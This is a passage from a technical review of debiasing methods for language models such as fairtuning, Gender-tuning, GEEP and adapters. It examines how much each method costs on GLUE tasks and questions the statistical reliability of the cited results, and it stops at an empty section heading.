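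This case is probably worse than typical. The average accuracy on that copy was 69.6, against 84.04 on the GLUE copy of the same task, so some of the runs may have trained badly. But if Qian and colleagues' models had varied as much, the difference between two medians of five runs would typically have been off by about 3 points, which is more than any of their published RTE changes. For QQP, the same calculation gives an error of about 0.2 points.

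The first preprint of the fairtuning paper shows how unstable the RTE results are. The table gives the change in each score from ordinary fine-tuning to fairtuning, calculated from the preprint's GLUE results.

| Model | CoLA | SST-2 | STS-B | QQP | RTE | QNLI | Average | Average without RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBERTa, 3 GB | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
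| FairBERTa, 16 GB | −2.1 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −3.2 | +0.3 | −0.75 | −0.26 |
| RoBERTa, 3 GB | −1.9 | +0.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −0.2 | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | −1.7 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +4.7 | +0.2 | +0.50 | −0.34 |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB | −3.3 | +1.0 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | +0.1 | −0.82 | −0.70 |

RoBERTa with 16 gigabytes of pretraining text gained 4.69 points on RTE in the preprint and lost 1.80 in the published version. The difference amounts to 18 examples, for the same kind of model, method and task. (The preprint's text attributes the gain to FairBERTa, but its table lists it under RoBERTa.) Qian and colleagues suggest that RTE varies more because it is small or because it contains many names, though its small size seems enough to explain the variation.

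Without RTE, the noisiest task, average GLUE scores fell slightly after fairtuning. In the preprint, all five models' averages fell, by 0.26 to 0.70 points. Including RTE turned two of those losses into gains, so accuracy seemed not to suffer. The published version, which isn't independent of the preprint, shows a similar loss without RTE of about 0.71 points for the 16-gigabyte RoBERTa.

The preprint also supports the pattern by task. CoLA scores fell for all five models, and STS-B scores fell for four. SST-2 scores rose for three models and fell for two. QNLI scores rose slightly for four of the five.

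Choosing the training settings on the same validation sets adds a little more uncertainty. On a set as small as RTE, one of the six combinations of settings can score highest partly by chance. This can raise the scores of ordinary and fairtuned models by different amounts, so part of the difference between them may be due to chance.

In the preprint, the team wrote that fairtuning "does not significantly degrade" performance, but they reported no significance test. With tasks this small, even a nonsignificant result would have been weak evidence that fairtuning has no effect on accuracy. Their tables suggest that it lowers scores by roughly half a point to a point on average, mostly on tasks where the exact wording matters.

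### Do sentences about women lose more?

A GLUE average combines sentences that a debiasing method could affect with many that mention no one. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, argue that the average therefore understates how much debiasing lowers performance. If a method lowers accuracy only on sentences containing gendered words, and those are a fifth of the validation set, overall accuracy will fall by only a fifth as much as accuracy on those sentences.

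They tested this with BERT on all nine GLUE tasks. One of their debiasing methods was the simplest form of CDA, which swaps gendered words using a word list and adds the swapped examples to the originals. They compared the debiased model with an ordinary one on the whole validation set and on three overlapping groups of examples: those containing female words, male words, or occupation names.

The table shows the change in score after CDA. MNLI is an entailment task like RTE. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in WNLI it has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

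| Task | Validation examples | Examples with female words | Change, all examples | Change, female words | Change, male words | Change, occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1,043 | 174 | −1.36 | −3.42 | −2.01 | −1.45 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 187 | −0.11 | −0.81 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 513 | −1.01 | −1.95 | −1.34 | −1.10 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 7,415 | −0.21 | −0.69 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
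| RTE | 277 | 113 | −1.16 | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.13 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 2,149 | −1.13 | −1.42 | −1.19 | −1.27 |
| MNLI | 9,832 | 3,467 | −0.55 | −0.90 | −0.71 | −0.63 |
| MRPC | 408 | 101 | −0.96 | −1.28 | −1.31 | −1.03 |
| WNLI | 71 | 27 | −2.82 | −3.07 | −2.82 | −2.71 |

Scores fell on all nine tasks, and on each task they fell more for examples with female words than for the whole set. On the six tasks that Qian and colleagues used, the average drop was 0.83 points overall and 1.58 points on examples with female words.

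QQP shows the dilution most clearly because it has the most data. A loss of 0.21 points on all 40,430 question pairs is about 85 extra errors, and a loss of 0.69 points on the 7,415 pairs with female words is about 51. So 60 per cent of the net extra errors fell on the 18 per cent of pairs with female words.

The most striking figure, 3.42 points on CoLA, is based on much less data. The group contains only 174 sentences, and if its ratio of acceptable to unacceptable sentences is similar to the full set's, 3.42 points corresponds to two or three sentences. On RTE, the loss for female words is between one and two examples.

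The overall loss is similar to that from fairtuning. CoLA and STS-B fall in both studies, and SST-2 and QQP hardly change. The exception is QNLI, which falls by more than a point in Kaneko and colleagues' experiment but hardly at all under fairtuning. Fairtuning may therefore also cause a larger loss on sentences about people than the overall scores show.

Qian and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the sentences the perturber could rewrite, but their figures allow a rough worst-case estimate. Those sentences make up 45.6 per cent of CoLA's validation set. If the whole loss of 0.97 to 1.72 points fell on them, their score would drop by about 2.1 to 3.8 points. The same calculation for STS-B gives 1.9 to 3.3 points. Both estimates are approximate because correlations don't divide between groups as neatly as accuracy does. A loss of 3 points on sentences about people would be harder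 to call negligible, especially in a method intended to treat those people more fairly.

### More swapped examples, more damage

Kaneko and colleagues also varied the fraction $r$ of examples in which they swapped gendered pronouns, raising it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each step, they measured how far performance fell below that of the original model. They used the three largest tasks, QQP, MNLI and QNLI.

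If swapping causes the loss in accuracy, the loss should grow as $r$ does. It did for all three groups of examples on all three tasks. On the full QQP and MNLI validation sets, the loss rose and fell without a clear trend, as one would expect if many unaffected examples were masking the effect. On the full QNLI set, the loss followed much the same pattern as in the group with male words.

More swapping also reduced the measured bias, which fell as $r$ rose. To measure it, the team took models trained on MNLI and gave them sentence pairs such as "The driver owns a cabinet" and "The man owns a cabinet". The first sentence doesn't reveal the driver's gender, so the right answer is "neutral", meaning that the second neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. A model that associates drivers with men may wrongly answer that the second follows.

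An accuracy loss that grows steadily over eleven settings is better evidence than a single comparison because it is less likely to arise by chance. However, Kaneko and colleagues plot these results as curves without error bars, so it is hard to judge how regular the trend is.

Their explanation is that a word list ignores context. It turns "She gets pregnant" into "He gets pregnant", which teaches the model something false and may erase useful knowledge about gender. The perturber can make the same kind of mistake, since it changes a person's gender whether or not the result is plausible. But it should produce fewer ungrammatical sentences like "changed him schedule".

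### Problems with the comparison

Kaneko and colleagues' numbers may not hold for fairtuning. They tested only one model, BERT-base, and used crude swaps that changed only gender. They also kept the original examples, which fairtuning discards. Keeping the originals would probably make their method less harmful to accuracy than fairtuning, but the crude swaps would make it more harmful, so it isn't clear which method harms accuracy more.

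It is also unclear when they applied the debiasing. They first say they applied their methods "during fine-tuning in downstream tasks", which would make the experiment very similar to fairtuning. But in describing the experiment with $r$, they say they debiased the pretrained model and then fine-tuned the debiased versions for each task. That would be closer to FairBERTa, which showed no loss on average.

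The paper doesn't mention repeated runs or random seeds. Some results for small groups are also hard to reconcile with the published counts. WNLI has only six validation examples with occupational words, so changing one prediction moves accuracy by 16.7 points, yet the reported change is 2.71 points. A change that small can't come from a single run, though it could come from an average over dozens.

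The counts of male words look wrong too. The paper reports male words in 5,371 of the 5,463 QNLI examples, or 98 per cent, but Qian and colleagues' perturber changed gender in only 18.4 per cent of the same validation set. The perturber makes one change per example and may choose age or race instead of gender. That can't fully explain the gap, because it found something to change on any of the three axes in only 31.2 per cent of QNLI. RTE has the same problem, with male words reported in 269 of 277 examples.

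One possible cause is that the program matched strings of letters instead of whole words. The QNLI example about Warsaw contains "many" and "this", which include "man" and "his", although neither sentence refers to a man. "The" contains "he", which would be enough to put most English passages in the male group. The female group could have a milder version of the problem, since "other" and "where" contain "her".

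If this is what happened, it affects the interpretation more than the overall scores. Nearly all of QNLI would be in the male group, which would explain why the results for that group and the full set are so similar. The female group would mix texts about women with texts that are just longer, since a longer text is more likely to contain any given string. Its larger losses might reflect length or difficulty. Or the loss on texts that really are about women could be even larger, with the neutral texts lowering the group's average loss. A recount using whole words would settle which.

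The argument about dilution doesn't depend on these counts. To show that a debiasing method is harmless, researchers should report accuracy on the examples it can affect. This would be easy for fairtuning, because the perturber already identifies those examples.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The nearest recent experiments test related methods, not fairtuning itself. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of three models on about 6,400 news sentences, half of them gender-swapped copies of the other half. They then fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way on SST-2. They did this separately for "he" and "she", for "his" and "her", and for men's and women's names, with ten random seeds each time.

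The debiasing had a strong effect on the pretrained models. Before it, BERT-base considered one of the pronouns "he" and "she" about 2.4 times as likely as the other in a typical sentence about an occupation. Afterwards, the two were nearly equal. Accuracy on SST-2 hardly changed:

| Words swapped | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he/she | BERT-base | 92.3 | 92.4 | 0.567 |
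| he/she | BERT-large | 92.6 | 92.4 | 0.806 |
| he/she | DistilBERT | 90.5 | 90.6 | 0.312 |
| his/her | BERT-base | 92.3 | 92.1 | 0.027 |
| his/her | BERT-large | 92.6 | 93.2 | 0.013 |
| his/her | DistilBERT | 90.5 | 98.1 (probably a misprint) | 0.033 |
| Names | BERT-base | 92.3 | 92.4 | 0.263 |
| Names | BERT-large | 92.6 | 93.1 | 0.011 |
| Names | DistilBERT | 90.5 | 90.6 | 0.126 |

The 98.1 for DistilBERT can't be right. Given the spread between runs that Hossain and colleagues report, a jump of more than seven points would give a p-value far below 0.033. Two digits were probably exchanged, and the true figure is probably about 90.9.

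The results show no sign of a meaningful loss in accuracy. Hossain and colleagues set their threshold for significance at 0.01, and none of the nine changes meets it. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, four would be significant, but three of those are improvements and the only loss is a quarter of a point. The baseline also seems to be a single score for each model, in which case the test ignores random variation in that run and the p-values are too small.

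This test is more careful than most because it uses ten seeds, but SST-2 is one of the tasks where a loss was least likely. It was the least affected of the nine tasks in Kaneko and colleagues' experiment, and its score barely changed under fairtuning. A similar test on CoLA and STS-B would be much more informative. Hossain and colleagues list further tasks as future work.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* has evidence on whether better rewrites reduce the drop in accuracy. The researchers first debiased BERT on gender-swapped news commentary and then fine-tuned it on GLUE tasks. In their test of whether BERT still rates meaningful phrases as more likely than meaningless ones, the model debiased with plain word swaps scored about 11 points lower than the original, while the one debiased with rewrites from a larger language model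 scored only about one point lower.

After fine-tuning, the model trained on the better rewrites was more accurate on QNLI than the one trained on plain swaps, but about equal or only slightly better on RTE and SST-2. This fits the one clear difference between Kaneko and colleagues' results and those for fairtuning, which is that QNLI accuracy fell with a word list but not with the perturber. Crude swaps may therefore be responsible for the loss. The results also suggest that GLUE is a fairly insensitive test of damage to a pretrained model, because models ten points apart in the phrase test differed little in accuracy on two of the three tasks.

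## How do related debiasing methods fare on GLUE?

Related debiasing methods have lowered language models' GLUE scores by anywhere from zero to more than six points. The largest losses came from retraining all of a model's weights for a long time on a narrow collection of text, and swapping the gendered words in that text caused only a small part of those losses. Most of these experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, so they mainly show how the methods compared on small models of that period.

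The methods differ mainly in when they debias the model. Fairtuning does so during fine-tuning, by changing the data, while most of the others change the pretrained model first and then fine-tune it as usual. Some of these update every weight, while others freeze the model and train a small added part.

### Measuring bias in the model itself

The fairscore requires a finished classifier, but most researchers in this area have instead measured associations inside the model. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) used three such tests, all of which recur in later studies.

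The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts words into bland sentences such as "this is a [word]" and compares the model's numerical representations of them. Let $s(w)$ be the average similarity of a sentence $w$ to sentences with male words, minus its average similarity to sentences with female words. If $X$ is a set of sentences about careers and $Y$ a set about family, the effect size is

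$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{SD}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)},$$

where SD is the standard deviation. Zero means that the model links neither gender more closely with careers. Researchers usually ignore the sign and average the sizes over six tests.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped text than to a version that goes against the stereotype, with an ideal score of 50 per cent. Meade and colleagues point out that random choices would also score 50 per cent, so a better score may only mean that the model has become worse at modelling language.

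### Masking gendered words during fine-tuning

The method most similar to fairtuning is Gender-tuning (Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which also alters a task's training examples and keeps their labels. A program masks every word that appears on a list of gendered words, a language model fills in the blanks, and the classifier learns to predict the original label from the result. Examples without gendered words go straight to the classifier.

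Both networks learn from one joint loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perturb}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}}.$$

The first term is the error in filling in the blanks, the second is the error in predicting the label, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. Fairtuning uses one fixed rewrite of each example, whereas Gender-tuning makes a new one in every epoch. In the Gender-tuning paper's example, "he" becomes "girl" in the first epoch, "boy" in the second and "She" in the third.

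The first term is a strange choice for a debiasing method, because it is lowest when the model restores the original word, and so teaches the model to put "he" back where "he" was. It does discourage nonsense, such as turning an "excellent actor" into a "wonderful murderer" in a positive review. Gender-tuning removes gender far more often than it swaps it. Of 300 rewrites the team examined, 46 per cent had a neutral word, as when "his usual intelligence" became "the usual intelligence", and only 17 per cent had switched to the other gender. In 29 per cent the model restored the original word, in 7 per cent it chose a different word of the same gender, and in 1 per cent it produced a marker for an unknown word.

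The team compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a control that masked a random 5 per cent of each text. The bias columns give the average SEAT effect size after fine-tuning. The CoLA scores appear in the paper as accuracy but are evidently Matthews correlations.

| Model and task | Bias, ordinary | Bias, Gender-tuning | Bias, random masking | Score, ordinary | Score, Gender-tuning | Score, random masking |
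|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.176 | 0.331 | 91.97 | 92.10 | 92.66 |
| BERT, CoLA | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.343 | 56.51 | 56.60 | 56.85 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.365 | 0.091 | 0.178 | 91.30 | 91.32 | 91.61 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.630 | 0.461 | 0.605 | 93.57 | 93.69 | 93.92 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 0.210 | 0.166 | 0.201 | 57.35 | 58.54 | 57.55 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.350 | 0.230 | 0.290 | 92.03 | 92.09 | 92.51 |

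Gender-tuning had the lowest bias in all six rows, and task scores never fell. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues present the higher scores as an advantage of their method, but random masking raised scores more in five of the six rows. The gains may therefore come from masking itself, which gives the classifier more varied examples, rather than from debiasing. They are also small. On SST-2, gender-tuning improved BERT's score by 0.13 points, or about one sentence out of 872, while random masking gained about six sentences.

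The bias result for BERT on SST-2 is weaker than its average suggests. The score fell from 1.15 to 0.31 on one of the six SEAT tests, which compares how closely men's and women's names are linked with mathematics and art. The average score on the other five rose slightly, from 0.11 to 0.15. The QNLI result is more convincing because scores improved on five of the six tests.

Removing the first term of the joint loss raised BERT's bias on SST-2 to 0.395, higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. On QNLI, bias without the term was still far lower than after ordinary fine-tuning (0.168 against 0.365). The term seems to help, but these results don't establish how.

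In *fairBERTs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) also debias during fine-tuning. They train a network to remove gender information from the classifier's internal representation of a text, but they tested the method on toxic comments and Yelp reviews instead of GLUE.

### Extra pretraining on swapped text

The more common approach is to continue pretraining an existing model on swapped text before fine-tuning it. Meade and colleagues did this with four models, training each for 2,000 steps on a tenth of English Wikipedia plus gender-swapped copies of the sentences. They then fine-tuned the models on all nine GLUE tasks and averaged the results of three runs.

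The last column below leaves out WNLI and is a calculation from their scores for each task.

| Model | SEAT effect size | StereoSet (50 is ideal) | GLUE, nine tasks | GLUE without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 → 0.722 | 60.28 → 59.61 | 77.74 → 77.52 | 82.0 → 82.5 |
| ALBERT | 0.623 → 0.953 | 59.93 → 55.85 | 79.10 → 78.08 | 83.6 → 82.5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.940 → 0.880 | 66.32 → 64.43 | 81.28 → 80.97 | 84.4 → 84.8 |
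| GPT-2 | 0.113 → 0.480 | 62.65 → 64.02 | 73.01 → 74.21 | 76.7 → 78.2 |

WNLI has only 71 validation examples, and these models learned nothing useful from it. RoBERTa averaged 56.34 per cent, or 40 out of 71, the same score as always giving the more common answer. BERT scored lower than that both before debiasing (43.66) and after (38.03). This meaningless change accounts for the entire drop in BERT's overall score. On the other eight tasks, BERT gained almost half a point, mostly from RTE, which is also noisy.

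GPT-2's gain also comes mostly from one task, CoLA, where its score rose from 29.10 to 37.57. That accounts for more than three quarters of the improvement in its average. GPT-2 started far behind BERT on CoLA, so it may simply have benefited from more training on Wikipedia. A control trained on the same amount of unswapped text would show whether the swaps contributed.

The effect on bias is less clear. BERT and ALBERT became more biased on SEAT but less biased on StereoSet, and GPT-2 became more biased on both. However, SEAT had shown no statistically significant gender bias in the original GPT-2, and Meade and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the test.

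They found that the other techniques they could test on GLUE also mostly did little harm to performance. One of them, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a simple classifier to detect gender in the model's representations and then removes the information the classifier used. It lowered BERT's SEAT effect size to 0.204 and its GLUE score by about a point, again entirely because of WNLI. Stronger dropout, which randomly switches off more of the network during the extra pretraining, was the exception, lowering ALBERT's CoLA score from 55.51 to 12.37.

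Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever a task needs, even if debiasing has removed it. This would explain why GLUE scores stay high after debiasing, but it would also mean that fine-tuning might restore the bias. They measured bias before fine-tuning and GLUE scores after it, so their results don't show whether any model was both less biased and good at a task.

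In *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) provide some of the little evidence on race. Their method is based on a psychological theory that people stereotype groups by warmth and competence. They trained BERT to make its representations of African American, European American and Mexican American names unrelated to words for either quality. A second term in the loss penalised other changes to the representations.

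Before this training, BERT associated European American names with warmth and African American names with coldness, with an effect size of 0.77. Afterwards, the effect size was −0.12, which was not statistically significant. The team tested names not used in training, a precaution missing from the fairtuning experiments.

They tested only five small GLUE tasks. SST-2 and STS-B fell by 0.2 points each, MRPC fell by about 2, and RTE rose by 1.4. WNLI rose from 32.4 to 42.3, and the team suggests that stereotypes interfered less with the model's answers once its bias was reduced. Chance is a better explanation, because both scores are below what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Without WNLI, the average fell by about 0.15 points.

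### When extra pretraining does serious damage

Fatemi, Xing and colleagues got a very different result from the same basic approach in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021). They collected Wikipedia sentences that mention professions, added gender-swapped copies, and continued RoBERTa's pretraining on the resulting 6.1 gigabytes of text. RoBERTa's average on eight GLUE tasks fell from 86.5 to 80.2. CoLA fell from 64.1 to 38.9 and RTE from 78.4 to 60.2, while scores on tasks with large training sets hardly changed.

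They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. Their remedy, Gender Equality Prompt (GEEP), freezes RoBERTa and uses the extra training only to learn a new word representation for each of 303 professions. These representations total about 232,000 numbers, or 0.21 per cent of the model's size. They start from random values, which also discards whatever the old representation of a word like "nurse" encoded about gender.

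The team tested for bias with Winogender, a set of sentences in which a model has to decide whether a pronoun refers to a person with a given profession or to someone else. They reported results at several points in training.

| Extra training steps | Winogender accuracy, all weights trained | GLUE, all weights trained | Winogender accuracy, GEEP | GLUE, GEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.9 | 86.5 | 50.9 | 86.5 |
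| 20,000 | 51.6 | 82.7 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| 50,000 | 54.6 | 80.7 | 64.5 | 84.5 |
| 100,000 | 57.3 | 80.2 | 64.5 | 83.3 |

GEEP's headline result, in the bottom row, is a loss of 3.2 points on GLUE. After 20,000 steps, it had lost only 0.6 points and already had nearly all of its Winogender gain. Training it five times as long added very little to that gain and caused more forgetting.

Training length probably also explains much of the disagreement with Meade and colleagues, who saw no damage to RoBERTa on CoLA or RTE. They trained on about a million text sequences, while Fatemi and colleagues used more than 25 million. When Fatemi and colleagues trained BERT for only 10,000 steps, its GLUE average fell by 0.7 points when they trained all the weights and by 0.4 points when they used GEEP.

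In their most useful experiment for judging fairtuning, they trained on the same Wikipedia sentences without swapping genders, to separate the effect of the swaps from that of the extra training. When they trained all the weights, RoBERTa's GLUE average still fell to 81.4. So 5.1 of the 6.3 lost points came from further training on a small, narrow corpus, and the swaps accounted for only 1.2. Fairtuning has no extra training stage, and FairBERTa learned from a full-size corpus from the start, so neither should suffer this kind of forgetting.

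For GEEP, the swaps mattered more, accounting for 1.8 of the 3.2 points. About 60 per cent of those 1.8 points came from CoLA, where the score was 59.6 without swaps and 50.5 with them. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that their word list missed rare words such as "spinster", so the program changed a pronoun but left the noun. It is hard to see how this could lower the score so much, because GEEP changes only the representations of professions. For a CoLA sentence that mentions none, fine-tuning starts from the same model as before. Either a few sentences about professions had a very large effect or the fine-tuning itself was unstable.

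Winogender accuracy is also an imperfect measure of bias. The original RoBERTa scored 50.9, close to what it would get by guessing between the two candidates. A model could improve by getting better at pronouns in general, without treating men and women more alike. The team's other test measures bias more directly, using the gap between the likelihoods BERT assigns to "he" and "she" in sentences about a profession. The average gap was 0.44 originally, 0.16 after training all weights and 0.13 with GEEP.

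### Adapters

An adapter is a small network inserted into each layer of a frozen model. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, used adapters to store the debiasing separately from what BERT already knew. If $h$ is the layer's output for a word and $r$ is the value that the layer would pass on without normalising it, the adapter computes

$$\text{Adapter}(h, r) = U \cdot g(D \cdot h) + r.$$

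The matrix $D$ compresses the 768 numbers representing the word to 48, $g$ is a nonlinear function, and $U$ expands the result back to 768. Adding $r$ means the adapter only has to learn a correction. The adapters contain about 885,000 weights in total, less than 1 per cent of the number in BERT.

The debiasing method ADELE trains adapters on 105 million sentences from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, including gender-swapped copies. When the whole model, including the adapters, was then fine-tuned on two GLUE tasks, the STS-B score rose from 88.78 to 88.93 and the MNLI score fell from 84.77 to 84.13.

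They measured bias after fine-tuning, which makes their results more relevant to fairtuning than most. For STS-B, they compared the similarity ratings for pairs like "A man is walking" and "A nurse is walking" with the ratings for the same pairs with "woman" in place of "man". The average difference fell from 0.313 to 0.121. For MNLI, they used nearly two million sentence pairs such as "The woman bought a car" and "The physician bought a car", where the right answer is always "neutral". BERT gave that answer for 1 per cent of the pairs. The debiased model did better, at 13 per cent, but was still wrong on most of them.

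To find out why so little of the effect survived, they fine-tuned on different amounts of MNLI data. The debiased model was much fairer than BERT with 10,000 examples, but had lost most of that advantage with 25,000. They call this "fairness forgetting", though results varied a lot between runs. It fits the suggestion by Meade and colleagues that models relearn during fine-tuning what debiasing removed, and is a good reason to intervene in the task data instead. QQP has far more than 25,000 training examples, enough to remove most earlier debiasing if it behaves like MNLI, yet fairtuning stabilized predictions most on QQP.

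Lauscher and colleagues also found a way to preserve the effect. They froze BERT and the debiasing adapters, put a second set of adapters on top, and trained only those on MNLI. The share of correct "neutral" answers rose to 56 per cent, but accuracy on MNLI fell to 81.30, about 3.5 points below ordinary BERT. They didn't report a version with task adapters but no debiasing adapters. Training so few weights probably lowers accuracy by itself, and it might also limit how much bias the model picks up from MNLI, so it is unclear how much of either change came from the debiasing.

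*An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) later compared adapters with two other ways of training a few added weights, and with training the whole model, all on the same swapped Wikipedia text. *FairLangProc* (2025) describes a Python package of fairness methods that includes an implementation of the adapter-based method ADELE.

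Xie and Lukasiewicz found that adapters worked best for reducing gender bias. BERT's CrowS-Pairs score went from 57.25 to 51.68, close to the ideal of 50, while training the whole model only brought it to 56.11. Adapter training also changed less than 0.3 per cent as many weights as training the whole model. The scores are averages of five runs, and the result for the whole model varied much more between runs.

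The same methods often failed on race and religion. Adapters worsened BERT's score on the religious part of CrowS-Pairs from 62.86 to 68.00. Xie and Lukasiewicz blame the word lists, which are shorter for race and religion and contain more ambiguous words. The perturber might do better on race because it learned from human rewrites and can use context.

They tested on WinoBias, not GLUE, and trained the original models on it either in full or with adapters. On the harder sentences, BERT scored lower with adapters (66.3) than with full training (69.5), but the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was smaller (0.5 points rather than 2.9). This comes from a single run, so the smaller gap may be due to chance.

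### Newer results

The most recent results here come from *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (February 2026), in which Parihar and colleagues continued training models on swapped sentences that a larger language model had rephrased. The table compares this with plain word swaps. The language score is how often the model prefers a meaningful phrase to a meaningless one.

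| Model | Training | StereoSet bias (50 is ideal) | CrowS-Pairs bias (50 is ideal) | Language score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 | 63.96 |
| BERT | Plain swaps | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 | 56.71 |
| BERT | Rephrased swaps | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 | 66.48 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 | 57.04 |
| GPT-2 | Plain swaps | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 | 59.39 |
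| GPT-2 | Rephrased swaps | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 | 66.01 |

The combined score multiplies the language score by a factor that is 1 when the bias score is 50 and 0 when it is 0 or 100. A model that looks unbiased only because it has become incoherent therefore gets a low combined score. BERT's combined score was lower with plain swaps than with no debiasing, and slightly higher with rephrased swaps.

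The advantage of rephrasing largely disappeared after fine-tuning. BERT did about as well with plain swaps as with rephrased ones on two of the three task-based bias tests, and GPT-2 did so on all three. The team published the QNLI, RTE and SST-2 accuracies only as graphs.

Their comparison with older methods is less reliable. Their GPT-2 scores for Self-Debias and SentenceDebias match those reported by Meade and colleagues, but with the two methods swapped. Meade and colleagues also gave the original GPT-2 a language score of 91.01, compared with 77.46 here, so the two sets of results evidently come from different set-ups.

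Hossain and colleagues' 2025 experiment, which found no meaningful loss on SST-2, also measured both bias and task performance.

### Comparing the methods

The table puts the main results beside those for fairtuning. "Before" means that the method changes the model before ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method and model | Stage | Bias measure | Change in bias | Change on GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairtuning, average of four models | During fine-tuning | Fairscore (lower is better) | 4.3% → 3.5% | Six tasks: 83.9 → 83.2 |
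| Gender-tuning, BERT (Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues) | During fine-tuning | SEAT effect size (lower is better) | 0.291 → 0.176 | SST-2: 91.97 → 92.10 |
| Short extra pretraining, BERT (Meade and colleagues) | Before | SEAT effect size (lower is better) | 0.620 → 0.722 | Nine tasks: 77.74 → 77.52 |
| Short extra pretraining, GPT-2 (Meade and colleagues) | Before | SEAT effect size (lower is better) | 0.113 → 0.480 | Nine tasks: 73.01 → 74.21 |
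| Warmth and competence, BERT (Ungless and colleagues) | Before | Effect size for names and warmth (0 is ideal) | 0.77 → −0.12 | Four tasks, without WNLI: 84.3 → 84.2 |
| Long extra pretraining, RoBERTa (Fatemi and colleagues) | Before | Winogender accuracy (higher is better) | 50.9 → 57.3 | Eight tasks: 86.5 → 80.2 |
| GEEP, RoBERTa (Fatemi and colleagues) | Before | Winogender accuracy (higher is better) | 50.9 → 64.5 | Eight tasks: 86.5 → 83.3 |
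| ADELE, BERT (Lauscher and colleagues) | Before | Correct "neutral" answers (higher is better) | 1% → 13% | MNLI: 84.77 → 84.13 |
| ADELE with task adapters, BERT (Lauscher and colleagues) | Before and during fine-tuning | Correct "neutral" answers (higher is better) | 1% → 56% | MNLI: 84.77 → 81.30 |
| Adapters, BERT (Xie and Lukasiewicz) | Before | CrowS-Pairs (50 is ideal) | 57.25 → 51.68 | Not tested |
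| Rephrased swaps, BERT (Parihar and colleagues) | Before | StereoSet (50 is ideal) | 59.95 → 57.75 | Three tasks, graphs only |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because no formula converts a SEAT effect size into a fairscore. Even SEAT and StereoSet give conflicting results on whether the same BERT improved. The two SEAT results for BERT aren't comparable either, because Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues measured the model after fine-tuning and Meade and colleagues measured it before. Fairtuning also covers race and age, while most of the other rows cover only gender.

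The GLUE columns have similar problems. Including WNLI in the average can turn a gain into a loss, as it did for BERT. Baselines also differ between papers, even for the same model. The original RoBERTa scored 57.6 on CoLA for Meade and colleagues, who used fixed training settings, and 64.1 for Fatemi and colleagues, who reported the best score from several settings.

A fair comparison would apply each method to the same model, fine-tune it on the same tasks with several random seeds, and compute each classifier's fairscore and accuracy. Gender-tuning would be the easiest method to test first, since it needs only the task data and a word list.

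## Does a steadier prediction mean fairer treatment?

Steadier predictions mean fairer treatment when a person's gender, race or age doesn't affect the right answer, as in most GLUE examples. Even then, a classifier can make more mistakes about one group than another. In other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, the right answer sometimes depends on the group, and a classifier that never changes its answer when the group changes will get some cases wrong.

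### The case for invariance

Qian and colleagues give the example of a review, "Sue's restaurant was to die for". If Sue becomes Yitong, the review is just as positive, because all the praise is in the rest of the sentence. A classifier that labels one version positive and the other negative must be wrong about one of them. As long as both versions have the same correct label, we can conclude this without a theory of justice, or even knowing what that label is.

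Social scientists use the same reasoning to detect discrimination by people. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) cites a 2004 field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that differed in racially suggestive names. Callback rates differed substantially, which is hard to defend because the names had nothing to do with the applicants' qualifications.

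Invariance also takes little work to test, because the perturber can rewrite any English dataset that mentions people, so researchers don't have to write a special bias test set for each task.

### When the right answer depends on the group

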